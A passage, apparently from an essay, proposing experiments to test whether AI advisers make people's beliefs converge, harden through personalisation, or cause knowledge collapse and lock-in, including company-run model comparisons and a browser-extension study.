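Researchers could randomly assign people to different AI advisers, or to none, for a year and ask everyone the same questions at the start and end. Some questions should have answers that become known later, and others should concern values. If shared advice makes beliefs more alike, people with the same adviser should become more alike than people with different ones, and should pick up its particular mistakes. If personalisation matters more, people with the same adviser should drift apart as each comes to hold their original views more firmly. If all the AI groups converged equally and the group without an adviser didn't, the systems would probably be too similar for competition between them to help.

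Testing the economists' model would require a different trial. Researchers could vary the accuracy of the advice, then measure how much people still find out for themselves and how much of that they share where others can use it. They could then estimate the elasticity, which matters more to the prediction of collapse than any figure researchers have so far.

AI companies are in the best position to test for lock-in. A company could train one version of a model on recent conversations and another without them, randomly assign users to each, and see whose beliefs became more uniform and harder to change with new evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a smaller experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Volunteers would have to let researchers rewrite their chatbot's advice for months, and the people who rely on that advice most may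 be reluctant to agree.
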